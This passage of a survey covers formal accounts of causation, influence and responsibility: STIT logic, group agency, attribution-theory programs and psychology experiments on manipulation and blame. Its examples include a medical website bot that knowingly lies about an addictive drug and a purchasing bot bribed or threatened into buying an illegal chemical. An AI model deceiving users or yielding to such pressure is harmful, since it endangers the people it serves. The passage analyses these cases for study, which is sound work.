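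Kerkhove and colleagues prove that if a group's choices are a but-for cause of an outcome, the group had a strategy that would have prevented it, provided that everyone else behaved as the causal model prescribes. The detector could have brought about a collision by staying silent, because the assistant brakes only on a signal. If the assistant did not have to follow the model and could brake without a signal, the detector could not have brought about a collision alone, so an agent can be a cause of what another agent does without having the power to force it.

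For causes that are not but-for causes, the group must also include the agents whose choices we hold fixed. For example, when a lieutenant stands ready to replace the captain, the captain cannot save the prisoner alone, but the two officers can if both stay silent. Similarly, the owner and manager who ask at the same moment can keep the gate open only together, though in their case the pair is itself the cause.

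Kerkhove and colleagues state their results as equivalences, but inferring causes from strategies works only for groups with no unnecessary members. For example, the detector and the assistant can also bring about a collision together, but the pair is not a cause of avoiding one. The signal is a cause by itself, and AC3 excludes larger sets that contain it. They acknowledge that each tree covers one context, that the model has no chance or loops, and that one must already know which facts to hold fixed when a cause is not a but-for cause.

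### When the intention belongs to a group

All these models require the modeller to know in advance who the agents are. Jørgensen and colleagues ask when several agents together count as one. They treat a group as an agent if its joint behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it rationally pursues a goal. To make this precise, they compare a detailed model of the members with a simpler model in which the group is a single decision-maker. The simpler model is a valid abstraction if a change to the detailed model always has the same result as the corresponding change to the simpler one.

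Jørgensen and colleagues take one of their examples from machine learning. In an actor-critic system, an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts the reward each action will bring. The actor's utility is the predicted reward, and the critic's utility depends on how accurate its predictions are. Neither has the real reward as its goal, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a model with a single agent that maximizes the real reward is a valid abstraction of the pair.

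They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries would pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. Compared with assuming no change, this reduced the error by 95.0% under a voting system that uses payments to encourage honest votes and by 88.6% when the median voter decided, but increased it by 9.3% when a randomly chosen citizen decided. So whether "the country wants less pollution" is a useful description depends on how the country turns its citizens' wishes into a decision.

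Jørgensen and colleagues define when a group is an agent, but not when it has an intention. Ward and colleagues show that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the causal graph has a path from its decision to the outcome and another from the outcome to its utility. This result can be applied to Jørgensen and colleagues' actor-critic example, where the actor's decision affects the real reward but the actor's utility depends only on the critic's prediction. The critic's utility depends on the real reward, but its prediction does not affect that reward within a single round. Neither can therefore intend to obtain the real reward, but the pair can if they are modelled as one agent.

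An instruction could therefore give a group an intention that none of its members has. If an engineer changes which results earn a reward, the critic learns to predict the new rewards and the actor follows the new predictions. The pair then pursues a new goal, even though the engineer never communicated with the actor and each component's utility is unchanged. An investigator who checked only the components' intentions would miss the one that the engineer caused.

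## Influence that leaves the other agent a choice

An equation such as G = R makes the worker's intention follow automatically from the manager's request. If the worker could not have refused, it is odd to say that he chose to lock the gate. But if he could have refused, it is unclear in what sense the manager brought about his choice.

Lorini and Sartor (2014), in *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence*, try to explain how one agent can influence another and still leave the other a choice. They begin with G. E. Moore's view that people act freely if they would have acted differently had they chosen to. That can be true even when something determined their choice. A manager can therefore leave the worker able to refuse, but arrange things so that the worker, given what he wants, will not refuse.

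### Choices in a branching future

Lorini and Sartor use STIT ("seeing to it that") logic, which Nuel Belnap and colleagues developed to describe what agents bring about. It represents time as a tree that branches towards the future. Each point in the tree is a *moment*, and each complete path through it is a *history*, one possible course of events. An action rules out some histories. When the worker locks the gate, he rules out the histories in which it is open at that moment, but he doesn't settle whether it will rain or whether the driver will turn up. A *choice* is therefore the set of histories that the agent's action leaves possible.

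An agent *sees to it* that p if p is true on every history in its choice, whatever the other agents do. In this sense everyone always sees to it that two plus two is four. The *deliberative* operator excludes such cases by adding that p must be false on some other history through the same moment. If □p means that p is true on every history through the moment, then:

[i dstit]p = [i stit]p ∧ ¬□p

The added condition requires only that the outcome might not have occurred. This is weaker than the but-for test, which requires that the outcome would not have occurred if the agent had acted differently.

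STIT also makes two assumptions about how choices fit together:

- **Independence of agents.** When several agents choose at the same moment, none of them can take away another's options. Broersen and Meyer (2014), in *Action, Failure and Free Will Choice in Stit Logic*, read this as freedom of choice, which they distinguish from freedom of will. The assumption does not cover earlier choices, so the manager can affect what the worker does later.
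- **No early choice between later branches.** If two histories separate only when the worker decides, the manager cannot pick one of them beforehand.

The rule about later branches and the deliberative operator together turn the original puzzle into a theorem. Suppose the manager's choice guarantees that, at the next moment, the worker will deliberately see to it that the gate is locked. The manager cannot choose between histories that separate only at the worker's moment, so his guarantee covers all the histories that pass through that moment. The gate is locked on all of them, which makes the locking inevitable by the time the worker acts. Nobody can deliberately see to something inevitable, so the manager cannot see to it that the worker deliberately sees to it that the gate is locked.

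Unlike STIT, an older logic by Ingmar Pörn allows one agent to bring it about that another brings something about. Lorini and Sartor prefer the STIT result because they think an outcome is due to an action only if it might not have happened without that action.

### Influence through a rational choice

Lorini and Sartor's solution is to guarantee less. The manager does not see to it that the worker locks the gate, only that he locks it *if he chooses rationally*. A rational choice here is one that fits the agent's own preferences. With X for "at the next moment", agent i influences agent j to bring about p when:

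[i infl j]p = [i stit] X (if j's choice is rational, then [j dstit]p)

This avoids the contradiction because the tree still contains histories in which the worker chooses irrationally and leaves the gate open. He has a real alternative, but he would not want to take it.

In Lorini and Sartor's example, an apple, a banana and a pear are on a table. Agent 2 likes apples best, then bananas, then pears. Agent 1 chooses first and eats the apple. Agent 2 can now eat either the banana or the pear, but only the banana fits her preferences, so agent 1 has influenced her to eat the banana. Agent 1 said nothing to her and may just have wanted an apple. Influence in this sense need not be deliberate or involve communication.

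An agent can also influence someone through a third agent. Lorini and Sartor prove that the owner influences the manager to influence the worker to lock the gate exactly when she influences the manager to ensure that, one moment later, the worker will lock the gate if he chooses rationally. The owner's influence therefore guarantees that the gate is locked only if the manager and the worker both choose rationally.

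They also prove that nobody can influence two agents to bring about conflicting results at the same time. Suppose the manager influenced one worker to make sure the gate is locked and another to make sure it is open. Each worker has at least one rational choice, and since their choices are independent, both could choose rationally at once. The gate would then be both locked and open, which is impossible.

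### Changing the payoffs, and influence towards inaction

Agent 1 influenced agent 2 by removing an option. An agent can also influence another by changing the value of its options while leaving them all available. Suppose a company's purchasing bot chooses rationally between a licensed chemical, which is worth 5 to it, and an illegal one, which is worth 3. It would buy the licensed one. A dealer then offers a reward worth 4 for buying the illegal one, which raises the value of that option to 7. The bot can still buy the licensed chemical, but it will now buy the illegal one because of the dealer's influence.

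A threat can have the same effect. If the dealer threatened a penalty worth 3 for buying the licensed chemical, the value of that option would fall to 2 and the illegal one would again be better. The formula does not distinguish the bribe from the threat, although people may judge only the threat to be coercion. It also does not distinguish a good purpose from a bad one. Lorini and Sartor suggest adding a logic of obligation to separate permissible from impermissible influence. *Influence and Responsibility* (Lorini and Sartor, 2015) defines the responsibility of accomplices in terms of influence.

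A model in the logic lists which choices are rational for each agent at each moment, but it does not include the numbers. Lorini and Sartor acknowledge that it does not derive the rational choices from the agent's preferences over outcomes. The logic also has no operator for intentions. If an employer pays the man at the pump to keep pumping poisoned water, the employer influences him to poison the household, because he could have stopped and the household would then have been safe. The formula gives this result whether or not the man intends the poisoning.

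An agent can also influence another agent to do nothing. Suppose the manager promises the worker an early finish if he leaves the gate alone. Leaving it alone is one of the worker's choices, so the formula applies with "the gate stays open" as p. But the worker must still be able to lock it. If the manager instead took away the only key, the gate would stay open on every history, and the manager would have prevented the worker from locking it rather than influenced him not to.

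### Changing beliefs

A requester in the goal logic cannot change anyone's mind by lying. *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* (Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues, 2021), however, allows for false beliefs. In this model, an agent has a set of histories consistent with what it knows, and it considers some of them plausible. It believes whatever is true in all the plausible ones. Each history is good, neutral or bad for the agent.

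In their example, John has back pain and visits a medical website, where a bot recommends a drug. The bot promises that the drug will remove the pain without causing dependency, although it knows the drug is addictive. John buys the drug and starts taking it. His wife, Ann, finds out it is dangerous and removes the pills from the closet, so he stops.

The beliefs the bot must give John depend on how he deals with risk. An *optimistic* agent compares the best plausible result of each option, and a *pessimistic* agent compares the worst. Suppose John thinks that taking the drug could turn out well or badly and that not taking it would be neutral. He takes it if he is optimistic but not if he is pessimistic. To influence a pessimistic John, the bot must also convince him that he will not become addicted.

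Bonnet and colleagues define influence and deception in terms of persuasion. Agent i *persuades* agent j of p if i knowingly and deliberately sees to it that j will believe p at the next moment, even if j already believes it. Agent i *influences* j if i knows that j is optimistic and can take a certain action, and persuades j that this action would be good and that none of the other available actions would be. Agent i *deceives* j if i persuades j of p while believing that p will be false. The table shows the varieties they distinguish.

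| Type of persuasion | What the persuader thinks of the claim | What the persuader thinks believing it will do to the listener |
|---|---|---|
| Malevolent deception | false | harm |
| Benevolent deception | false | good |
| Reckless deception | false | does not know |
| Smooth-talking | does not know whether it is true | not specified |

The bot's false assurance about addiction is malevolent deception. If the bot had described only the drug's real benefits and let John draw the wrong conclusion, it would have persuaded him of the benefits without deceiving him about them. Bonnet and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model deception by telling the truth. They also model only successful deception, so a lie that nobody believes does not count as deception.

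Their proof that the bot influences John assumes that its suggestion will make him believe what it says about the drug. This is similar to the goal logic's assumption of full compliance because John cannot doubt the bot, although he can still weigh his options himself.

Bonnet and colleagues also conclude that Ann influences John not to take the drug, although he has only one option left once she has hidden the pills. By Lorini and Sartor's definition this is not influence, for the same reason as with the key. The results differ because Bonnet and colleagues use the plain operator for the influenced agent instead of the deliberative one. The plain operator is too permissive here. If the manager knowingly locked the gate himself, when the worker would have left it open, he would count as having influenced the worker to see to it that the gate was locked. Bonnet and colleagues mention that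 one could use the deliberative operator instead, which would remove this result.

### Hard cases for the definition

Lorini and Sartor count requests as a way of influencing people, but they explain influence as a change in someone's options or payoffs, and a plain request may change neither. Suppose the manager asks the worker to lock the gate, and the worker does not care what the manager wants, expects no reward or punishment, and learns nothing new. His rational choice is the same as before, so the request has given him no reason to lock the gate.

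If such a request works, one can say that it must have changed the payoffs after all, perhaps because the worker likes to be helpful. The logic allows the modeller to list locking the gate as rational after a request and irrational without one. But then the modeller supplies the explanation, rather than the logic. The goal logic has the opposite problem, because in it a request changes the actor's goals directly, whether or not the actor has any reason to comply.

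If an actor is irrational, what it was influenced to do can differ from what it does. The dealer may have influenced the bot to buy the illegal chemical even if the bot, through some fault, buys the licensed one. Conversely, suppose a captain threatens a rifleman who would still rather refuse than shoot, but the threat makes him panic and fire. The threat caused the shot, but the captain did not influence him to fire, because firing was not his rational choice. Davidson's climber example raised a similar difficulty for explanations of action.

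The definition also excludes cases where the actor is *indifferent* between two options. Suppose a storm warning rules out a drone's preferred route and leaves a second and a third that are equally good. If the drone takes the second route, the warning is a but-for cause of that choice. But the sender did not influence the drone to take the second route, since it could have taken the third just as rationally. The sender influenced it only to take one of the two. If there had been even a tiny reward for using the second route, the sender would have influenced the drone to take it.

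Finally, the actor might have *acted anyway*. If the worker's grudge against the driver already makes locking the gate his only rational choice, the manager's request meets the basic definition although it makes no difference. Lorini and Sartor therefore define *strong influence*, which adds that the actor's rational choice was not going to bring about p whatever happened at the influencer's moment:

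[i sinfl j]p = [i infl j]p ∧ ¬□X (if j's choice is rational, then [j stit]p)

The grudge now rules out strong influence. Lorini and Sartor say the extra condition requires that the action would not have occurred if the influencer had chosen differently, but their formula is weaker. It requires only that at least one alternative choice might have led to a different result.

In the fruit example, suppose agent 1 eats the pear and agent 2 then eats the apple, her favourite. By the formula, agent 1 has strongly influenced her to eat the apple, because agent 1 could have eaten it instead of the pear. Halpern's definition of an actual cause gives the same result, because it also allows a comparison with any alternative value. This may seem too broad, since she would also have eaten the apple if agent 1 had taken the banana. Under both definitions, one has to decide which alternatives are worth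 considering.

### Guarantees and actual causes

Influence depends on what the influencer's choice guarantees will follow, whereas actual causation concerns what brought about something that has already happened. The table shows how both apply to the worker and the gate, using Halpern's modified definition for causes of the locking.

| Case | Influence | Strong influence | Actual cause |
|---|---|---|---|
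| The manager offers a bonus that makes locking the best option, and the worker locks the gate | yes | yes | cause |
| The same offer, but the worker irrationally leaves the gate open | yes | yes | nothing to cause |
| The offer makes the worker indifferent, and he locks the gate | no | no | cause |
| The worker's existing grudge would have been enough | yes | no | not part of a cause, if the grudge is in the context |
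| The owner and the manager ask at once, and either request is enough | yes, for each | yes, for each | each is part of a cause |
| The owner and the manager ask at once, and both requests are needed | no, for either | no, for either | each is a cause |

When either request is enough, the owner's request guarantees the locking whatever the manager does. It also meets the condition for strong influence, since both could have kept quiet. When both requests are needed, neither person can guarantee the locking alone, although the gate would have stayed open if either request had been missing. In that case, an investigator who looked only for influence would find that nobody had influenced the worker, unless the definition also covered groups.

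STIT does settle whether the worker's grudge is part of the context, which causal models leave to the modeller. In STIT, only what is still open at the moment of the request can vary. The grudge already exists by then, so it is part of the context.

The requirement that an action guarantee its result is a more serious limitation. If the lock sometimes jams, a worker who turns the key does not see to it that the gate is locked, even when the lock works. The manager can therefore influence him to turn the key but not to lock the gate. Most real requests can fail in a similar way, yet when the lock works, people still say that the manager had the gate locked.

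An agent can also guarantee an outcome without causing it. Sergot (2021), in *Actual Cause and Chancy Causation in stit*, notes that people often read "x sees to it that p" as "x causes p" or "x is responsible for p". He presents a legal puzzle in which one person poisons a traveller's water, a second pricks the container, and the traveller then sets off and dies. Assuming there was no other water, the poisoner had already ensured that the traveller would die if he went, and the second person's action did not change that. But by the time the traveller died, the container held neither water nor poison, and he actually died because the second person had left him with nothing to drink.

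To get that answer, a theory has to track how the death came about. Halpern's definition does this by holding selected facts at their actual values, but basic STIT has no equations with which to do so. Streit, in *Responsibility in Non-Probabilistic STIT*, says that STIT logics allow some counterfactual reasoning but cannot fully encode causal reasoning the way structural causal models can. *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Seeing-to-it-that* lists influence among the concepts that researchers have analysed with STIT, but notes that reasoning in the logic is computationally hard, which makes it difficult to automate.

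Lorini and Sartor hope to extend their account with an older, backward-looking STIT operator. This *achievement* operator applies when something is true now but the agent could have made an earlier choice that would have left it false. It would cover what an influencer had actually achieved, whereas the influence formula also applies when the actor does not go along with the influencer.

Other versions of STIT add the tests for actual causes that lawyers use. They specify which actions interfere with which others, and treat an action as a potential cause of whatever it would bring about without interference. An action therefore no longer has to guarantee an outcome. A rifleman's accurate shot is a potential cause of death even if somebody could have knocked his arm aside. These versions then use either the but-for test or the NESS test to decide which potential causes were actual. NESS stands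 for "necessary element of a sufficient set", which is also what Beckers and Vennekens mean by a direct contribution. If two riflemen fire at once, each passes the NESS test because his shot was enough by itself.

These versions assume that the agents act simultaneously and that each action is complete in one step. That fits the two riflemen but not the captain, whose order comes first and takes effect only through what they do next. Their NESS test adapts Braham and van Hees's game-theoretic formulation, which *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) criticizes as too simple to handle indirect causation. A request is an indirect cause of what the actor then does. To identify which request actually led to an action, a STIT theory would therefore have to apply such a test across successive moments, which the influence formula already spans when it links the requester's choice to the actor's.

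## How people judge requests, orders and manipulation

Researchers often test a definition of causation against what people would say about examples such as a broken bottle or a dead prisoner. Psychologists have studied how people judge those who give orders and those who carry them out. Much of this work draws on *attribution theory*, which describes how people explain behaviour and decide who is responsible for its results.

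### Cause, coercion, intention and foresight

Mao and Gratch build on two versions of the theory, by Kelly Shaver (1985) and Bernard Weiner (1995). In both, people first ask whether a person caused the outcome, rather than the weather or a faulty machine. That person is normally responsible, but if someone coerced them, some or all of the responsibility moves to the coercer. The degree of responsibility then depends on whether the responsible person intended the outcome and whether they could foresee it.

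Shaver thought that people go through these questions in a fixed order and consider justifications and excuses last. An excuse can reduce blame while leaving the person responsible. Weiner did not assume a fixed order, and he emphasized whether the person could have acted otherwise. He also distinguished intending an act from intending its outcome, and thought the intended outcome matters more. For example, riflemen may intend to shoot at an enemy without intending to give away their own position.

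*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a later theory by Bertram Malle and colleagues. If people think the conduct was intentional, they ask about the person's reasons. Otherwise, they ask whether the person had a duty to prevent the outcome and was able to. People can therefore blame a manager for poor supervision even if the manager never wanted a worker to get hurt.

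### From a conversation to a responsible agent

Mao and Gratch turned the theories of Shaver and Weiner into a program. Its input is a record of what the agents did and said, together with background knowledge of what each action leads to, which other actions would serve the same purpose, and who has authority over whom. One set of rules covers the conversation:

| What happens | What an observer may conclude |
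|---|---|
| A requests something of B | A wants it |
| A orders B to do something | A intends it, and B has an obligation to do it |
| A, who is B's superior, makes a request | A wants it, and B has an obligation to do it |
| B accepts without being under an obligation, or already wanted to do it | B intends it |
| B accepts an obligation without having shown any willingness | A coerced B |
| B accepts an obligation after showing unwillingness | A coerced B, on stronger evidence |
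| B refuses | B does not intend it |
| B proposes something else | Both know of the alternative, and B prefers it |
| A knows of the alternative and repeats the order | A intends the original action and not the alternative |

Coercion in this sense doesn't require a threat. A subordinate who just answers "yes, sir" counts as coerced. A rifleman therefore counts as coerced whether he fires out of duty or out of fear, unless he has shown that he is willing.

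Other rules determine whether someone coerced to act was also coerced into a particular outcome. If B can carry out A's order in only one way, A has coerced B into all the effects of acting that way. If there are several ways, A has coerced B only into the effects they share. If the outcome also depends on something B chose to do, such as loading live bullets, A did not coerce B into that outcome. Someone who blocks B's other options also counts as a coercer. Mao and Gratch treat even a coerced act as intentional, because someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint decides to do so in order to stay alive.

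The program then assigns responsibility:

1. Start with the agent whose action directly produced the outcome. Agents who made that action possible have secondary responsibility.
2. If the agent with authority over the action coerced the outcome, move primary responsibility to that agent.
3. Repeat this one level up, until there is no further coercion.
4. Rate the responsibility as high if the agent now responsible intended the outcome, low if not, and medium if the evidence is unclear.

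The amount of blame is this rating multiplied by how bad the outcome was.

Mao and Gratch illustrate this with a dialogue from a military training simulation. A lieutenant orders his sergeant to send two squads to help another unit. The sergeant objects that this would split their forces and suggests sending one. The lieutenant repeats the order, and the sergeant passes it on to a squad leader, who obeys. Responsibility for splitting the troop passes from the squad leader to the sergeant and then to the lieutenant, whose responsibility is rated "high".

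The rating is high because the program classifies the split as intended by the lieutenant. It infers this because he knew of an option that would have helped the other unit without splitting the troop, and he rejected it. That inference could be wrong, because he may have thought that two squads would help more and accepted the split as a side effect.

This procedure replaces one primary culprit with another at each step upwards, so a coerced actor ends up with no primary responsibility. Rostamigiv and Khan's chain of explanation instead keeps every link.

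### Comparing the program with people

Mao and Gratch tested these rules on 48 graduate students and staff at the University of Southern California. The participants read about a company whose new program harms the environment, then rated how much they blamed the chairman and the vice president, from 1 (little) to 6 (lots). The story had four versions, and each received 30 sets of answers.

| Version of the story | Blame for chairman | Blame for vice president |
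|---|---|---|
| The vice president proposes the program, citing a report that it is harmless, and the chairman agrees | 3.00 | 3.73 |
| The vice president warns of the harm, and the chairman orders the program anyway | 5.63 | 3.77 |
| The vice president also suggests a harmless alternative, and the chairman insists | 5.63 | 3.23 |
| The chairman orders the program but leaves the method open, and the vice president picks the harmful one | 4.13 | 5.20 |

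The participants also answered questions about what the characters knew and intended and whether the chairman had coerced the vice president. The computer program's answers agreed well with theirs, with an average kappa of 0.732. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. When the vice president just said "Ok" to the order, 22 of 30 people thought the chairman had coerced her into starting the program, compared with 29 when she had first suggested an alternative.

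In every version, people put more blame on the person the program held primarily responsible, but the program got the amount of blame wrong. It gave the chairman a low rating in the two versions where he overrode a warning, because the harm was only a side effect of his pursuit of profit. In the version with the plain order, 20 of 30 people agreed that he did not intend the harm, but they still gave him nearly the maximum blame. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, he also did not intend the harm, since he would have given the order even if the harm had been certain to happen anyway. The test can therefore match ordinary judgements of intention and still be a poor guide to blame.

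People also still blamed the vice president even when the chairman had coerced her. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) suggests that those who implement a decision are held partly responsible because they directly cause the outcome, know what they are trying to accomplish, and work out when and how to do it.

In another experiment, Mao and Gratch compared their program with three other methods of assigning blame. The first always picks whoever directly caused the outcome, and the second always picks the highest authority. The third, a measure by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, uses causal models and what each agent knew. Twenty-seven people read four stories about a firing squad of ten and chose from a list who deserved blame. In the first three stories, only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which.

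| Story | Most common answer | Mao and Gratch | Chockler and Halpern | Direct cause | Highest authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commander | all the marksmen | match | match | no match | no prediction |
| A commander orders them to fire | the commander | match | no match | no match | match |
| They refuse, and the commander insists | the commander | match | no match | no match | match |
| Each marksman chooses live bullets or blanks | those who chose live bullets, with or without the commander | partial match | depends on the context | partial match | no match |

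In the story with no commander, 19 of the 27 participants blamed all ten marksmen, although nine had fired blanks. These 19 evidently thought that a marksman who tried to cause the death could be blamed without having caused it.

The comparison is unfair to Chockler and Halpern in the two stories where the commander's order is decisive. Their measure gives the commander a degree of blame of 1 and each marksman 1/10. Mao and Gratch counted this as blaming "the commander and all the marksmen", and therefore as a failure. But the list of answers didn't let people say they blamed the marksmen a little, the way people in the company experiment blamed the vice president a little.

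Language models now make such judgements too, though not very reliably. Yu and colleagues tested 32 of them on stories that include chains of command. In one, a general lets a platoon leader choose the target, and the platoon leader orders a soldier to hit a building, knowing, as the general does not, that there are workers inside. Two psychology experts rated each character's responsibility and blame as "no", "low", "medium" or "high", and agreed 86.8% of the time. On the 7,639 questions where the experts agreed, the best model gave the same answer 58% of the time.

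### Manipulators who give no order

People can also attribute an action to someone who never spoke to the actor. *Manipulating morality* (Phillips and Shaw, 2015) uses a story in which a government destroys food stores and farm machinery, and hungry workers raid a village and kill people. In one version the government planned the raid, and in the other it caused the shortage by accident. The workers know nothing of any plan, so their situation is the same in both. The 78 participants blamed the workers less when the government had planned the raid, with an average rating of 4.35, compared with 5.32 when the shortage was accidental.

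The effect depends on what exactly the government intended. In a study of 334 people, the government always planned a raid, but the workers attacked either the village it had in mind or a different one. People blamed the workers slightly less when they attacked the intended village (3.89) than when they attacked the other (4.27). Blame for the government hardly changed (6.05 and 6.01), so people were not simply moving blame from one party to the other.

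Phillips and Shaw think that the government's intention makes people see it as controlling the workers. In a study with 300 people and four stories, agreement that the manipulator "made" the actor do it averaged 5.27 when the manipulation was intentional and 3.51 when it was accidental. Agreement that the situation caused the action did not differ between the two cases, so people had not just imagined a worse famine. Earlier researchers had found no such effect in a story where a wife gives her husband an overdose and an ambulance centre then ignores her call. Phillips and Shaw point out that although the wife may have intended the death, she did not intend the centre to ignore her.

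Causal models can't reproduce this result without an extra assumption. The raid depends on the shortage in the same way whether the shortage was planned or accidental, so the government's action is a cause either way. Lorini and Sartor's definition of influence also leaves out the influencer's purpose. Bonnet and colleagues' definition requires deliberate persuasion, but it does not reduce the actor's responsibility.

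*Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) reports seven experiments, with 480 people each, that tested features of manipulation separately. In one story, something falls from a skyscraper into a businessman's coffee. He jumps up and knocks over a table, which kills a man called Cedric. The experiments varied what made him jump, from a pigeon that dropped a nut to a tourist who dropped a mind-controlling drug to have Cedric killed. Participants rated the businessman's causal role, moral responsibility, free will and blame, and Murray and Lombrozo averaged these ratings into a single score from 1 to 7.

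It made no significant difference whether the first link in the chain was a person, whether that person acted intentionally, or whether they foresaw what the businessman would do. Three other features did lower his score. The table gives the averages across all the stories for actors who intended the death.

| Comparison | Actor's score without the feature | Actor's score with it |
|---|---|---|
| The manipulator intends the actor's action, instead of only foreseeing it | 5.83 | 5.47 |
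| The manipulator also intends the death | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| The manipulator controls the actor's mind, instead of changing the surroundings | 5.42 | 3.63 |
| All these features together, compared with a non-human cause such as the pigeon | 5.74 | 3.52 |

Only mind control, which Murray and Lombrozo call *bypassing*, brought the actor's score below the midpoint of 4. The smaller effects may have little to do with manipulation, because the actor's intentions also lowered the manipulator's score. In the experiment on intending the actor's action, the manipulator's score was about half a point lower when the actor intended the death, even though the actor could not have influenced what the manipulator had already done. The manipulator reduced the actor's score by more than the actor reduced the manipulator's only in the experiments with bypassing.

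Murray and Lombrozo explain the results by how firmly an outcome depends on each person, meaning whether the dependence would hold in slightly different circumstances. The but-for test does not check this. Someone who intends an outcome will usually find another way to reach it if the first fails, so the outcome depends more firmly on that person and less firmly on everyone else in the chain.

An ordinary request works through the actor's own reasoning, so it is more like spilling the coffee than drugging it. But in Rostamigiv and Khan's logic, a request changes the actor's goals automatically, and people would probably judge such an actor much as they judged the drugged businessman.

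Force can change how people judge someone without changing what anyone intended. Martin and Cushman (2016) compared someone who chose to do the right thing but accidentally caused harm with someone who was forced to do the same thing, with the same result. People punished the person who had a choice more than the person who was forced. Bad intentions cannot explain this difference, because the person who had a choice meant well. The difference is easier to explain if people think that force reduces the actor's causal role.

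### "Caused", "enabled" or "allowed"

The word "cause" may suit some kinds of influence better than others. In *Causal language about social interactions*, Teo, Bergey and Gerstenberg (2026) showed animations of a farmer and a wizard to 300 people in the United States. The wizard could block or clear the farmer's path with a rock, put up a true or false sign about where gold was hidden, or add an apple to one of two fruit baskets. Participants then chose whether the wizard had "caused", "enabled" or "allowed" the farmer to get what he got, or had "made no difference".

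When the wizard removed a rock and the farmer got the fruit he seemed to want, people were split between "enabled" and "allowed". In the rock scenarios, they mostly reserved "caused" for cases where a rock kept him from that fruit. When the farmer instead acted on information from a sign, people most often chose "caused" or "enabled", and some chose "caused" even when the sign led him to the gold. When an added apple made him switch baskets, they strongly preferred "caused".

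Teo and colleagues predict these choices from three quantities: how much the outcome depended on the wizard's decision (C), whether the wizard acted (A), and how well the outcome fitted what the farmer wanted (V).

- "caused" = C × A
- "enabled" = C × A × V
- "allowed" = C × V
- "made no difference" = 1 − C

A speaker then tends to choose the most informative expression that fits. Leaving out any part of the model made its predictions worse. Without C, the average distance between predictions and answers rose from 0.073 to 0.179. This supports the counterfactual approach to causation, but suggests that the but-for test alone cannot predict which word people will use.

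When the farmer already knows where the gold is and the wizard does nothing, people tend to say that the wizard made no difference. The model predicts "allowed" too often in this case, because the wizard could have put up a false sign. Lorini and Sartor's notion of strong influence has the same weakness.

None of the animations includes a request. But people readily say that information "caused" a choice, which fits the formal result that the storm warning, not the request, caused the drone's intention on the original map.

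### What ordinary judgements can support

Agreement with such judgements is a reasonable test for a theory of how people use the word "cause", but it is weaker evidence about what responsibility is, partly because causal and moral judgements are not independent. *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008) describes evidence that moral judgements can affect causal ones, so someone who already excuses the workers might be readier to say that the government made them attack. Phillips and Shaw tested this reverse explanation in one study, where it fell just short of statistical significance. Their own explanation was only just significant in that study, but it held up much better in later ones.

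It is also unclear which judgements a theory should match. Cushman and Greene (2011) note that people's automatic judgements of cause and intent often conflict with the theories they hold on reflection. According to *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026), the weight people give to intentions also varies with culture, time pressure, the kind of wrong, and whether the wrongdoer is a relative or a stranger. All participants in the experiments on manipulation and causal language were in the United States.

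Even a universal judgement could be mistaken. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes the objection that no fact about how people judge implies how they ought to judge. Other philosophers reply that psychology can at least expose unreliable judgements. Judgements about the hungry workers may be an example, because the government's secret plan changed nothing that the workers knew or faced. The ratings don't show whether people are wrong to excuse the workers or whether responsibility depends on more than the actor's own situation.

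Research on how people judge manipulation can help predict what they will do, for example as jurors. In American law, a defendant can plead entrapment if a government agent induced a crime that the defendant would not otherwise have committed. Courts have focused on whether the defendant was already disposed to commit the crime and how strong the inducement was. Phillips and Shaw's results suggest that jurors may also be more lenient if the agent created the temptation on purpose, even if the defendant never knew this.

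## Measuring each agent's share in a joint outcome

Definitions of actual causation classify an event as a cause, part of a cause, or neither, but blame comes in degrees. Mao and Gratch's participants blamed the chairman a lot and the vice president a little, and a court that divides compensation between several defendants needs numbers. Researchers have proposed several measures that turn causes into degrees or types of responsibility. These often give different results for the same event because each measures something different.

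### How close an action came to being decisive

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from an election. If Mr B beats Mr G by 11 votes to 0, each voter is a cause of his victory under Halpern and Pearl's permissive definitions. If he wins by 6 to 5, each of his six voters is a cause too, but each vote seems to matter more. Chockler and Halpern's *degree of responsibility* captures this:

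degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other variables that must change from their actual values before the outcome depends on the action. An action that is not a cause has degree 0.

In the 6–5 election, any of the six majority voters could have reversed the result alone, so k = 0 and each has degree of responsibility 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters must switch before one vote becomes decisive, so k = 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. In a 1001–0 election, the degree falls to 1/501. When two riflemen fire at once, each shot has degree 1/2 and the captain's order has degree 1. In Stewart's squad of eight, each soldier has degree 1/8.

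Degrees of responsibility are not shares of a whole, since the six voters have degree 1 each, which adds up to 6. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. One use they suggest is testing whether a system can tolerate faults, and criticality is the right thing to measure there. A component with degree 1 for the system's success is a single point of failure, while a component with degree 1/3 has enough backup for the system to survive two failures.

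The measure largely ignores the size of a contribution. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives the example of two voters who both back the winner, one controlling 1,000 votes and the other controlling one. If the first voter can split the block, the second voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2, because changing one variable, the first voter's allocation, from 1,000 votes on one side to 500 on each is enough to make the single vote decisive.

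Chockler and Halpern try to account for the size of each agent's contribution by giving variables weights. In their example, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch, which can bear 999 pounds, collapses. They say that each person has degree of responsibility 1/2 and that weights would shift responsibility towards the first. But the porch would have held either load alone, so each person passes the but-for test and has degree 1, with or without weights. The weights would help if the porch could bear only 99 pounds, because either load would then be enough to break it and the weighted degrees would be 0.9 and 0.1.

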